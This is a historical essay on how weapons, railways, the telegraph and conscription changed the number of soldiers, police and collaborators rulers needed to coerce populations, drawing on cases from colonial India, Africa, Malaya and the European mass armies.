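# How Technology Has Changed the Number of People Needed to Coerce a Population

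## Why rulers need enforcers and how their numbers are measured

Coercion means making people obey by force or by a believable threat of it. All states use some, such as when police arrest people who break the law or tax offices seize property. Dictatorships, colonial governments and occupying armies rely on it far more, because fewer of their subjects would obey them willingly. Enforcers are the people who carry out coercion for a ruler, including soldiers, police officers, guards, censors and intelligence clerks. Since the nineteenth century, new weapons, vehicles, filing systems and cameras have changed what enforcers spend their time on, and have reduced the number a ruler needs in some cases and increased it in others.

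Rulers need enforcers because one person can watch and strike very few others. In the early 1550s Étienne de La Boétie asked, in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, how a tyrant with two eyes and two hands could spy on a whole country and beat it into submission. He answered that the tyrant borrows eyes, arms and feet from the people he oppresses.

His eyes, arms and feet already make a rough list of jobs, but a fuller one has six entries. Suppose that a district several days from the capital drives out the tax collector and stops paying. To bring it back into line, the ruler's people have to do all of the following:

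- Learning who resists. Somebody must find out which households have stopped paying, who talked them into it and where those people sleep. Enforcers watch, question, read letters and search records. They also use informants, people who report on others to the security services without being regular employees.
- Deciding what to do. Reports conflict, and some of them accuse harmless people. An official has to choose whom to arrest, whom to frighten, whom to buy off and whom to leave alone.
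- Reaching them. A force has to get to the district, preferably before the leaders scatter.
- Overpowering and moving them. Enforcers break up the crowd, enter the houses, and take prisoners to a place where the ruler can hold them.
- Guarding them. This is slow work that eats up people. A single guard post has to run for 168 hours a week, which takes more than four guards on forty-hour weeks, and about five once some fall ill or go on leave. The district needs guarding as well as the prisoners, since the tax strike may start again when the troops go home.
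- Supplying and maintaining the whole. All these people need pay, food, transport, ammunition and repairs, and other people provide them.

A technology may help greatly with one of these tasks and not at all with another. A fast vehicle gets enforcers to a district sooner but doesn't help them work out who organised a strike. Residual tasks are those that people must still do after a technology has taken over the rest. A ruler's need for people often depends more on these tasks than on the technology itself.

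The number of enforcers matters politically because enforcers can refuse orders, fire over the heads of a crowd, desert or change sides. A ruler who needs a hundred thousand of them has to keep a hundred thousand people reasonably content. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. Hannah Arendt argued in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that governments have always had overwhelmingly better weapons than their populations, but that this advantage lasts only as long as the army and police obey. She noted that weapons changed hands in the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, sometimes within hours. She thought only robot soldiers could free a ruler from depending on the obedience of enforcers.

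If a soldier refuses orders alone, the others will punish him. A ruler can therefore survive for a long time with an unhappy army, as long as each soldier expects the rest to obey. La Boétie overlooked this when he thought that a tyrant would fall if the people simply stopped serving him. Refusal can also be quieter than mutiny. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes officials who disagree with particular orders and who know better than the ruler which protests repression cannot control. That knowledge gives them room to defy him.

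### The enforcer ratio

The usual measure of how heavily a ruler polices a population is the enforcer ratio, the number of enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants:

enforcer ratio = (enforcers ÷ inhabitants) × 1,000

In 1952 Britain was fighting communist guerrillas in Malaya, which had 5,506,000 inhabitants. Britain had close to 40,000 regular soldiers there, along with 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables. That made about 111,100 full-time enforcers, or 20.2 per 1,000 inhabitants, roughly one for every fifty people.

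These figures come from Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. James Quinlivan worked at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US military, and he wanted to know how many troops it takes to restore order in a country where order has broken down. It may seem odd to divide by the whole population when only a few thousand people are in revolt. Quinlivan's reason was that most of the force never chases rebels. It protects villages, controls movement and cuts the rebels off from food and help, and the amount of that work grows with the number of inhabitants. The ratios he collected vary about tenfold:

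| Case | Enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 |
| Police in the United States, early 1990s | 2.3 |
| Indian forces against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | about 20 |

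The ratio of enforcers to population depends a good deal on who is counted. Malaya also had a Home Guard of 210,000, not all of them armed or active at any one time, and including them raises the ratio from 20 to about 58 per 1,000 people. Including civilian employees of police departments raises the American police ratio from 2.3 to 3.1 per 1,000.

The ratio also leaves out enforcers who are resting or retraining. Quinlivan calculated that an army can give its soldiers twelve months between six-month tours if it deploys a third of its units at a time. At that pace, keeping 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants on the ground requires 60 in the army. He estimated that holding a single city of one million, even with a little over 10 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, could take about a quarter of the regular infantry battalions the US Army had in 1995.

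### Is 20 per 1,000 a threshold?

In his 1995 article, Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", included operations that did not end in success, and argued that sufficient forces were necessary for success but did not guarantee it. He set no threshold for winning, but military planners came to treat 20 enforcers per 1,000 people as the number needed. Quinlivan was firmer in 2003, in a *RAND Review* passage reproduced in Belton's blog post *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (2003). He wrote that peaceful populations need one to four police per 1,000 people and that successful population control takes 20 or more. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps gave 20 as the commonly accepted minimum in their manual on counterinsurgency, a state's campaign against armed rebels who live among the population.

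The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in 2011 on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns fought since the First World War. He found no evidence that 20 per 1,000, or any similar threshold, separated success from failure. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, studied 41 campaigns and found that the density of forces did predict the outcome.

Two choices help explain IDA's result. IDA defined success in military terms, regardless of whether the government later lost politically. It also divided the number of troops by the population of the area where the fighting took place. If 20,000 troops fight in a province of one million people, in a country of ten million, IDA's method gives 20 troops per 1,000 people, while using the whole country's population gives 2.

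More enforcers could steadily improve a government's chances even if there is no point at which victory becomes likely, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, Woodford (2016) reviewed the recent studies and found they generally agree that more manpower goes with better outcomes, though he considered the wider debate unresolved. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments send the most troops where the revolt is worst, so a high ratio can be a sign of trouble, which would make manpower look less useful than it is.

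A ratio of 20 per 1,000 is still a useful reference point for comparing technologies. It is nearly ten times the ratio of ordinary American policing, and Britain sustained it in two long conflicts. But it is a poor guide to what any particular ruler needs, partly because forces with the same ratio may treat the population very differently. India held Punjab with 5.7 per 1,000, in a campaign that human rights organisations condemned for hundreds of disappearances and summary executions.

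### Labour, loyalty and the ruler's own people

The enforcer ratio measures how many people do the work of coercion. In arguments about technology and tyranny, this number is often confused with the number of people who could bring the ruler down by refusing to cooperate. A ruler may also care how many enforcers come from his own nation, sect, tribe or party. These three numbers can differ greatly.

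La Boétie wrote that five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred. Below them, a hundred thousand and even millions get something out of the arrangement. He thought the handful at the top kept the country in bondage, and he put little faith in the palace guards, who in his view had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved.

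Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) argues that only the military can defeat mass, organised and potentially violent opposition to a dictator, and that the military can exploit the dictator's dependence on it for its own ends. On this account, the number of people a dictator cannot do without depends on the threat, because a loyal police service can handle scattered critics but not an uprising.

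A ruler from a small group can rarely rely on that group alone for enforcers for long. If his group makes up a tenth of the population and he wants an enforcer ratio of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, one in five members of the group, counting children and the old, would have to serve. Few groups could bear that for long, so rulers commonly recruit auxiliaries, who are enforcers from the controlled population or from another subject people, and keep their own people for the most important posts.

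Britain relied heavily on local men in Malaya. Its regular soldiers there, including the local Malay Regiment, numbered about 7 per 1,000 inhabitants. Another 13 per 1,000, and the whole Home Guard, were police, constables and part-time guards, most of them local.

Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* examines how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from their own armies. These governments relied on family and sectarian loyalties, built a second armed force alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched each other as well as the public. Such arrangements let a ruler keep an army larger than he could fill with people he trusts.

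A new technology can push these numbers in opposite directions. Suppose locks and cameras let a prison service replace 1,000 guards with 100 guards and 20 engineers. Total labour falls by 88%. But the ruler could replace a guard within weeks and may not be able to replace the engineers, which gives them a power over the prisons that no guard had.

### Replacing labour or expanding the work

A force multiplier is anything that lets the same number of enforcers do more. A ruler who gets one will not necessarily employ fewer enforcers, because the number needed is the amount of work divided by the work one person can do, and the ruler controls the amount of work.

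Suppose a censorship office has 100 clerks who each check 50 letters a day, 5,000 in all, and a new machine lets each clerk check 500. If the ruler still wants only 5,000 letters checked a day, he needs 10 clerks. If he wants 100,000 checked, he needs 200. Checking more letters also turns up more suspects, including many false positives (harmless people whom the system marks as threats), so he may need more people to investigate, arrest and guard them.

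Whether a new technology reduces the number of enforcers a ruler needs depends on what the ruler wanted to do but previously could not. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) presents a game-theoretic model in which rulers who can suppress political action completely do so, while rulers with more moderate capacity may allow some open opposition. If that is right, a technology that makes it easier to watch or arrest people could move a ruler from toleration to full suppression, which would increase the amount of enforcement work. The model only describes incentives, so historical cases are needed to show how often this has happened.

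Much of this expansion takes the form of preventive repression, which means acting against likely opponents before they organise. Responsive repression, in which a government crushes a protest after it starts, requires large numbers of people who can reach and overpower a crowd at short notice. Prevention consists mostly of learning who might resist and deciding what to do about them, day after day, with an occasional arrest.

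Prevention also makes coercion harder to measure. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, studied African provinces and US states, using rainfall to separate the effect of protest on repression from the effect of repression on protest. Where governments practised preventive repression, the study found no significant effect of dissent on responsive repression. Counting only crackdowns would therefore miss much of what those governments did, and counting only riot police would miss many of the people who did it.

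Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, regard prevention by specialised security agencies as the main way authoritarian leaders hold on to power. In their formal model, a security agent can use his position to press the ruler for a larger share of the spoils, or he can enrich himself through corruption that costs the ruler nothing directly. Corruption is the more dangerous of the two for the ruler, because opportunities for graft distort the agent's incentive to head off threats. The ruler is more likely to survive if bargaining with him is the agent's only way to gain.

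## Machine guns, railways and the telegraph in colonial conquest and garrisons

Between about 1880 and 1914 European states took over most of Africa with small armies. They then held it, as Britain already held India, with garrisons far below the 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants that Britain later kept in Malaya. Europeans had machine guns, railways and the telegraph, which the people they ruled mostly lacked. This advantage, the usual explanation for such small forces, accounts for the conquests better than for the decades of rule that followed, because a conquering army has to reach and overpower its enemy, perhaps only once, while a garrison has to find out who is resisting, collect taxes, and guard roads and prisoners for as long as the ruler stays.

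### The Maxim gun

In 1883, the American-born inventor Hiram Maxim filed the patent behind the first practical automatic machine gun. Older machine guns such as the Gatling fired only while a gunner turned a crank. According to Forgotten Weapons' *Maxim Prototype*, Maxim used the gun's recoil to reload it and planned from the start for belt-fed ammunition and water cooling.

Weapons and Warfare describes how the Maxim gun uses the recoil from each shot to load and fire the next. As the block that closes the barrel moves back, it draws a cartridge from a cloth belt, lines it up with the barrel and pulls the belt along by one. The same movement throws out the empty case and loads a spring, which drives the block forward to fire the new cartridge. The gun keeps firing for as long as the gunner presses the trigger and the belt lasts.

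At full speed the gun fired 550 to 600 rounds a minute. A British soldier of the 1890s fired about 12 with a magazine rifle, which held several cartridges. One gun with a crew of four could therefore fire as many bullets as 45 to 50 riflemen. The advantage was smaller in practice because crews stopped to change belts and armies had to bring some 600 cartridges to the battlefield for each minute of continuous fire.

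The Maxim gun had its first important success on 25 October 1893, when about 5,000 Ndebele warriors attacked a British South Africa Company column at night near the Shangani River, in what is now Zimbabwe. The column had 700 men, five Maxims, three other rapid-fire guns and two cannon. It lost four men and killed about 1,500.

### Omdurman, 2 September 1898

The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, is the standard example of what such weapons could do. Since the 1880s most of Sudan had been held by the Mahdists, followers of a religious leader who had driven out its Egyptian rulers. Britain, which controlled Egypt, sent General Herbert Kitchener to destroy their state. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* puts his army at 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops, and the Mahdist army at around 50,000. A journalist with Kitchener's army, quoted in Cartwright's *Battle of Omdurman*,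 wrote that it was "not a battle, but an execution". Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 434 wounded, according to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*. Estimates of the Mahdist dead run from 9,700 to 12,000, or at least 200 for each of Kitchener's dead.

Kitchener had 20 Maxims on land and 24 on gunboats in the Nile, but he also relied heavily on his 80 artillery pieces. Four batteries opened fire when the Mahdists were still 3,000 yards away. Ancient Origins' *Might Makes Right on the Field of Death* reprints the account of Winston Churchill, then a young cavalry officer, who watched the shelling and estimated that about five men fell to every shell.

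The rifles may have mattered even more. The 44 Maxims could fire at most about 26,000 rounds a minute, while 6,000 of the British troops firing their rifles 12 times a minute would have fired 72,000. These are upper limits, and Maxim crews could keep up a steadier fire than tired infantry, but the figures suggest that the machine guns fired a minority of the bullets. The first attack also suggests that the rifles were important. Kitchener's British troops and his Egyptian division had ten Maxims each, but the Mahdists got no closer than 800 yards to the British, who had magazine rifles, and came within 300 yards of the Egyptian and Sudanese battalions, who had single-shot rifles. Gunboats and field guns also helped the British part of the line, so the rifles may not explain all of the difference.

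Kitchener first had to get this firepower to Omdurman, hundreds of miles up the Nile from the Egyptian border. In 1884 and 1885 the Mahdists had besieged Khartoum, across the river from Omdurman, and a British relief force reached it two days after it fell. Kitchener avoided a similar delay by building a railway as he advanced. War History Online's *Battle of Omdurman* gives its length as 385 miles. The railway carried supplies and gunboats, three of which came from Britain in pieces and were assembled on the upper river. Kitchener also ran telegraph lines. Churchill concluded that fighting the Mahdists was "primarily a matter of transport", a remark quoted in City Journal's *Lessons of Winston Churchill's River War*.

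About two thirds of the victors at Omdurman were not British. Many of the Sudanese soldiers in the Egyptian army were deserters from the Mahdists or prisoners the army had taken. A brigade of three Sudanese battalions and one Egyptian battalion under Colonel Hector Macdonald did the hardest fighting. With three batteries of artillery and eight Maxims, it faced some 15,000 men coming from one direction and then turned to meet another attack from behind. Accounts differ on whether it won alone. Churchill thought Macdonald's men were firing wildly until a British regiment came up and saved them, but other writers say the British arrived after the attack had failed. Kitchener regarded Macdonald as the hero of the battle.

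The new weapons let Kitchener win at Omdurman with half as many soldiers as his opponent, and because he recruited Sudanese and Egyptians, his British troops numbered about a sixth of the opposing army. The Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa Abdullah, escaped with about 10,000 followers and fought on until November 1899.

### Adwa and unequal access to arms

The Mahdists had some modern weapons, including captured rifles, artillery and a few Maxims, but not enough of them, or enough skill in using them, to stand up to Kitchener's firepower. Opponents with better supplies did much better.

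In January 1895 an Italian colonial force of 3,883 men, all but 171 of them African soldiers, fought an army from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, at Coatit. The Tigrayans had about 19,000 men, 12,000 of them with rifles, but they lost. About 1,500 Tigrayans died, compared with 95 on the Italian side. When the Italian force caught up with the remaining Tigrayans two days later, they had almost no ammunition left.

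At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, Italy fought the army of the whole Ethiopian empire. Emperor Menelik II had bought modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers for years, and he brought between 73,000 and 100,000 men against an Italian force of roughly 14,500 to 17,800. About 6,000 of that force died and nearly 4,000 were captured. Ethiopia lost perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 dead and kept its independence.

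Menelik also outnumbered the Italians at Adwa by at least four to one, and the Italian brigades lost touch with each other on the way to the battle. But numbers alone can't explain his victory, because the Tigrayans had outnumbered the Italians by almost five to one at Coatit and lost. Menelik's army, unlike theirs, had enough modern weapons and cartridges to keep fighting on close to equal terms.

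This makes the European advantage in conquest look partly political. Modern weapons let one soldier do the work of many only as long as the other side lacked them, so the advantage lasted where African states could not buy them in quantity. European governments tried to prevent such purchases, and in the Brussels Act of 1890 they agreed to restrict imports of modern firearms across much of the continent.

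### How railways and the telegraph stretched a garrison

After a conquest, distance increases the number of soldiers a ruler needs to hold the territory. Suppose that any of ten towns might revolt, and that putting down a revolt takes 1,000 soldiers. If reinforcements need weeks to march from one town to the next, every town needs its own 1,000, or 10,000 in all. If news of a revolt arrives by telegraph within an hour and troops can arrive by rail within a day, the ruler can leave 100 soldiers in each town and keep 2,000 at a central junction, for a total of 3,000.

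That saving lasts only while no more than two towns revolt at once and rebels leave the railway and telegraph lines intact. The 100 soldiers in each town also still need informants to tell them who is planning resistance.

The Marquess of Dalhousie governed India from 1848 to 1856 for the East India Company, the trading company through which Britain then ruled. In an 1853 memorandum he argued that railways would let the government bring its main military strength to any point in as many days as it then took months. He began building India's telegraph at about the same time. By 1854, a government message between Calcutta and Bombay took less than a day, down from a month (Headrick 2010, *A Double-Edged Sword*).

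In 1857 Indian soldiers of the East India Company's army mutinied, and much of northern India rebelled with them. Railway building had barely begun, but the main telegraph lines were working. On 11 May operators in Delhi warned the station at Ambala that mutineers had entered the city. The news reached Lahore, in the Punjab, in time for British officers to disarm the Indian regiments there on 13 May. Headrick quotes a British official who later said that the "Electric Telegraph has saved India", and a correspondent of *The Times* who thought that without it the commander-in-chief's force would have been only half as effective.

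Both men had an interest in the story, and a telegram can't put down a revolt by itself. The disarming at Lahore worked because the officers still had troops on hand they trusted. According to Explorion's *The Army in India*, the Sikhs of the Punjab and the Indian soldiers of the Madras army stayed loyal and gave valuable help in suppressing the rising. The telegraph helped the British decide where to send troops, but it did much less to ensure that those troops would go.

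The government put up telegraph wires quickly after 1857 and had 28,000 kilometres of them by 1865. By 1895 India's railways were longer than Britain's. Links with Britain, the last source of reinforcements, also improved. News of the mutiny had taken forty days to reach London, but from 1870 a cable carried a message in about six hours. The voyage between Britain and India took four to six months until the 1830s, and by 1913 ships reached Bombay in three weeks. An Indian garrison could therefore count on reinforcements that earlier garrisons could not have summoned in time.

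### Who garrisoned India before and after 1857

The army in India shrank as railways and telegraph lines spread, as expected if they let a ruler hold the same country with fewer soldiers, but the fall has a more obvious explanation.

| Period | European soldiers | Indian soldiers | Indians per European |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | about 41,800 | 235,700 | 5.6 |
| Early 1857 | about 45,000 | about 235,000 | 5.2 |
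| Average after the reorganisation | about 60,000 | about 120,000 | 2.0 |

The figures for 1845 come from a table on the Victorian Web, and those for 1857 from *Indian Polity*, a survey of the administration by the British officer George Chesney. Chesney's total leaves out 35,000 men in forces that Indian princes kept at Britain's disposal. The later averages come from Explorion.

In the decades after 1857 the army shrank by about 100,000 men, more than a third. The number of Indian soldiers roughly halved, while the number of British soldiers rose by a third. Chesney put the population of India, including Burma, at 289 million. By his figure, the reorganised army had about 0.6 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and one British soldier for every 4,800.

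Britain cut the Indian part of the army because that part had mutinied, not because of the railway. The Company had three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, and most of the Bengal Army's Indian troops had turned on their officers. David (2001), in a doctoral thesis on that army, looked for the causes in its recruitment, a growing list of professional grievances, slack discipline and worsening relations between soldiers and officers. According to *Post-Mutiny Changes*, the British kept about 8,000 of the Bengal Army's 120,000 Indian soldiers. They also dismissed many soldiers who had stayed loyal.

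Their other reform was to fix the ratio of Indian to British soldiers. In 1859 a royal commission set it at two to one in Bengal and three to one in Madras and Bombay, counting only infantry and cavalry. Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates, gives a ratio of 2.4 to 1 for the whole army in India seventy years later. The commission also wanted the artillery to be European, except at stations where posting Europeans was inadvisable, and British troops took charge of the arsenals.

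That last rule reflects Britain's dependence on Indian soldiers. Britain could not afford to replace 120,000 of them, but it could keep the most destructive weapons in the hands of its own people, so that a second mutiny would start without cannon. British control of the cannon made the remaining auxiliaries less dangerous to their ruler but did not replace them.

The total number of enforcers did not clearly fall either. According to Hansard, a member of parliament in 1865 gave figures of 68,336 European troops and 274,713 Indian troops, police and other levies. If the Indian army proper was already near its later average of 120,000, police and levies outnumbered it. Some of the work of holding India had probably moved from soldiers to police. The army figures for 1857 exclude police, so a fair comparison would also need a count of police before the mutiny.

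The new lines also created problems for the government. They cost too much for officials to keep to themselves, so Britain opened them to the public, and Indians used them heavily. In 1878 the government of India gave itself the power to censor newspapers in Indian languages, and some papers avoided censorship by switching to English. Headrick argues that the same network later helped end British rule. News of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 excited nationalists in Bengal, and reports of Gandhi's campaigns brought together Indians from regions that had once had little contact. Railways can also carry organisers between strikes, as well as bring in soldiers.

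### The thin white line in Africa

Even fewer Europeans governed colonial Africa. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, counted the officials who ran provinces and districts in 33 colonies, using staff lists and colonial population figures. In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 European administrators ruled nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies, or about one for every 30,000 people.

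The number varied enormously between colonies:

| Colony, about 1937 | Africans per European administrator |
|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,843 |
| Belgian Congo | 15,084 |
| Kenya | 18,697 |
| Gold Coast (now Ghana) | 39,219 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 |
| Sudan | 60,643 |
| Niger | 203,076 |

The ratio of Africans to administrators depends heavily on who is counted. Historians long repeated a figure of 35,000 Africans per administrator for the Belgian Congo, based on 316 officials. Richens added 412 European agents whom that figure omitted, which more than halved the ratio. The population figures are also rough. More importantly, his count leaves out soldiers, police, clerks, interpreters and the technical departments. It shows how few of its own people a colonial power kept in the countryside, but is a much weaker guide to how many people did the work of coercion.

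Richens's explanation is that Europeans governed through Africans who already had authority, or who could plausibly claim it. Chiefs collected taxes, judged disputes and kept order under a European official's supervision. Frederick Lugard, the first governor of Northern Nigeria, gave this arrangement, called indirect rule, a formal theory. Richens argues that the practice was much older and more widespread than the theory. French officials did much the same under other names. In what are now Zambia and Malawi, collaboration was greater before Britain formally adopted indirect rule, when there were even fewer administrators. Where no suitable chief existed, officials created one, but he was of little use to them unless the community accepted him.

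Some statistical evidence supports this. The sociologist Matthew Lange measured indirect rule in former British colonies by the share of court cases that went to customary courts in 1955. The share ranged from under 40% in Gambia and Southern Rhodesia to over 90% in Nigeria. Richens compared Lange's measure with his own and found that colonies with fewer administrators per inhabitant generally relied more on customary courts. Gambia and Southern Rhodesia fit the pattern badly, perhaps because Gambia was small enough to govern directly and Southern Rhodesia had many white settlers.

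Anthony Kirk-Greene, who coined the phrase "thin white line", put more weight on the officials' confidence and competence than on collaborators. Richens agrees with those who think this flatters the officials. The case for his view is strong, because a single district officer among 50,000 people could not have collected a tax by force of personality if the chiefs had refused to help.

Chiefs also helped the government by drawing hostility away from it. An official in the Gold Coast reported in 1930 that any disturbances were invariably faction fights among Africans. People who might have fought the colonial state instead fought each other over who should be chief or who owned a piece of land.

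### Police, troops and "strangers"

Small forces of African police and soldiers under European officers backed the chiefs. *Law Enforcement in British Colonial Africa* (Deflem 1994) gives figures for three British colonies. Nyasaland, now Malawi, had some 400 policemen in 1914, and its army shrank from about 1,000 troops in 1921 to 250 in 1930. Mining and industrial companies had private forces in the towns larger than the official police, so the official figures understate the number of enforcers there.

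Kenya's police grew from about 150 men in 1896 to 2,000 in 1910 and some 5,000 by the end of the Second World War. In 1949 the force had 84 British officers and 269 British inspectors over more than 5,500 African sergeants and constables, so it was about 6% British. Outside the towns, unarmed tribal police under local chiefs did much of the policing. From 1913 the government could punish whole communities when a chief and his police failed to help catch criminals.

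Recruitment followed a principle that Deflem calls policing strangers by strangers. In the Gold Coast Britain enlisted many Hausa, whom it regarded as a "martial race". It avoided posting African policemen to their home districts, where they might sympathise with the people they policed. It also gave recruits good pay and exemption from the hut tax. *Colonial policing* describes similar recruitment from favoured groups in the French and Dutch empires. The policy provoked hostility, and in 1886 people in Accra stoned African policemen as traitors.

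In Kenya, the colonial police came to recruit heavily from outside the communities they were controlling. The Kikuyu, who were at the centre of the Mau Mau rebellion of the 1950s, made up 20% of the population but 2% of the African police in 1954. The Kamba made up about 12% of the population and 18% of the police.

### Did technology or collaboration keep garrisons small?

Niger had no railway under French rule, yet it had the fewest administrators per inhabitant of any colony in Richens's table. The French Congo had the most, although a railway linked its coast to its capital by 1934. If railways and telegraphs were the main reason garrisons were small, the pattern should have been the reverse. Two colonies are weak evidence, and Niger may have had few administrators partly because France barely governed much of the desert. Still, a ruler could evidently do without railways if he was content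 to leave most matters to chiefs.

India before 1857 is better evidence, because the East India Company actually controlled the country's resources. It ruled without railways, and mostly without the telegraph, by employing over 200,000 Indian soldiers alongside some 40,000 Europeans. Collaboration was enough to hold an empire before these technologies were widespread, for as long as the soldiers obeyed.

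Those who emphasise technology have a good reply, which is that it also helps explain why people collaborated. A chief who worked for the British had usually seen or heard what happened to those who fought them. After Omdurman, nobody in Sudan could expect to defeat a British-led army in the open, and the telegraph and railway made it likely that such an army would arrive if they rebelled. On this view, the 3,000 administrators depended on a much larger force, most of it stationed elsewhere, and a district officer with a handful of policemen was safe because everyone knew that force could be sent.

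Both accounts can be true, but cases where collaborators became scarce help separate them. In Kenya, Mau Mau supporters attacked Africans who worked with the government and kept information about crimes from the police. Britain had radios, vehicles and aircraft by then, along with a reputation for crushing revolts. The technology helped Britain win, but it did not let the garrison stay small. Britain more than doubled the police, to about 14,000 for some five million people in 1954, or 2.8 per 1,000, and also used the army. By that year the campaign had taken about 78,000 prisoners, all of whom needed guards.

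Nyasaland followed the same course a few years later. In 1959, when crowds stoned police stations, about 750 policemen could not cope. Britain raised the force to 3,000, including 200 police from Britain, and brought in some 2,500 soldiers from neighbouring territories. Moving in these reinforcements was easier than keeping control. The chiefs through whom Britain governed had by then lost much of their authority, the nationalist movement kept growing, and Britain handed over power in 1962.

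## Mass infantry and conscription: weapons that made rulers need more people

Railways and telegraph lines helped Britain hold India with fewer than one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants, but in Europe they made armies larger. Between the 1860s and 1945 the great powers put far more of their own men into uniform than before, and in the world wars France had over 15% of its population under arms. These decades are evidence against the view that better technology steadily reduces the number of people a ruler needs.

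### The levée en masse

In August 1793, with foreign armies on French soil, the revolutionary government decreed the levée en masse, a call-up of the whole nation. Unmarried men aged 18 to 25 had to fight first. Married men were to make weapons and move food, and women were to sew tents and uniforms and work in hospitals. In 1794 the army reached about 732,000 soldiers, double its previous peak.

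The usual account dates the mass army from this decree, because a government that speaks for the nation can demand service from everyone in it. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of war, also hold that the wars of the Revolution and Napoleon changed the nature of warfare. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, think the break was much smaller. The army was 2.7% of the population in 1794 but back to 1.4% by 1797, which was normal for the eighteenth century. Napoleon dropped the levée and returned to an older kind of conscription that let men with money buy substitutes. His army of 800,000 in 1812 was again 2.7% of the population. The French army had grown much faster in the seventeenth century, from about 55,000 men in 1610 to nearly 400,000 in the 1690s.

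### Why railways made armies larger

A large army needs a steady supply of food and ammunition. Before the railway, armies mostly fed themselves from the land they crossed, so the local harvest limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. France became the first country to rely heavily on railways in a war when it fought in Italy in 1859. By the First World War, trains could bring food to millions of men who stayed in the same trenches for years, and generals could command them by telegraph and telephone.

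Onorato and colleagues tested this explanation on the thirteen states that were great powers at some time between 1600 and 2000. They counted troops only in years when a state was at war, which gave them 443 observations.

| Century | Average wartime army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

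Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they made up about the same share of the population. Onorato and colleagues compared each state with itself over time and found no significant change after 1789. After 1859, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average, and their share of the population was 2.1 percentage points higher. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

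Adding the length of each country's railways to the calculation removed most of the jump in army size after 1859, as expected if railways caused it. The jump in the share of the population in the army shrank only to 1.2 percentage points, so something else was probably at work too. According to the study, with a few exceptions, states expecting war took over railways and influenced their routes but did not build more of them, which makes it less likely that governments built railways because they wanted large armies. Comparing Britain's army and navy also suggests that railways mattered, since trains can supply an army but not a fleet at sea. The army was about thirteen times as large in 1917 as in 1813, while the navy was only about two and a half times as large.

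Economic growth is the main rival explanation for the rise of mass armies. HistoryNet's account stresses that a growing population and farms that needed less human labor freed young men to fight. *Rise and fall of armies* makes a similar argument and also uses growth to explain why armies later shrank. As countries grew richer, they could spare more workers from farming, but soldiers also became expensive compared with equipment, so governments eventually bought equipment instead. The article quotes General William Westmoreland, who hoped in 1970 to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Onorato and colleagues still found a link between railways and army size after allowing for population and income, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

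The evidence on the decline is weaker. After 1970, around when guided missiles became practical, the share of the population in wartime armies fell by about two percentage points. A state that can hit a target from hundreds of miles away has less reason to send a large army. But excluding the two world wars removes the statistical link between cruise missiles and smaller armies, and the great powers have fought few large wars since 1970, which may be largely because of nuclear weapons.

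Mass armies also changed who had to serve. In the seventeenth century a rich state could hire foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch army. No state could pay market wages to millions of soldiers, so states used conscription, in effect a tax on labour, which was easier to enforce if nobody could buy an exemption. Austria ended such exemptions in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Italy in 1907. Britain and the United States introduced universal conscription during the First World War. Technology was not the only factor. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) studied more than 100 countries over 200 years and found that former British colonies were less likely to conscript, which they trace to a precedent from the English Civil War.

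### Andreski's military participation ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski asked in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) what happens to a society when its ruler needs many soldiers. His measure was the military participation ratio, roughly:

military participation ratio = people who serve in war ÷ total population

Soldiers, like enforcers at home, can refuse to do their job. A ruler who needs a few thousand soldiers can pay them well and ignore everyone else, but one who needs millions has to offer all of them something, such as pay, land or the vote. Costly weapons and long training reduce the share of the population that fights and widen inequality. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) also finds this in a formal model of warrior elites and peasants. Andreski thought that cheap rifles had made mass conscription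 possible and that conscription had in turn encouraged political rights, according to *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025).

The world wars fit this account quite well. Britain began conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. In countries that fought the mass wars of the twentieth century, the share of income going to the rich fell sharply and taxes on them rose. Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies at war mobilised a larger share of their people than other states did, by more than one percentage point. That difference may be an effect of democracy rather than a cause of it, perhaps because citizens who already have rights are more willing to fight.

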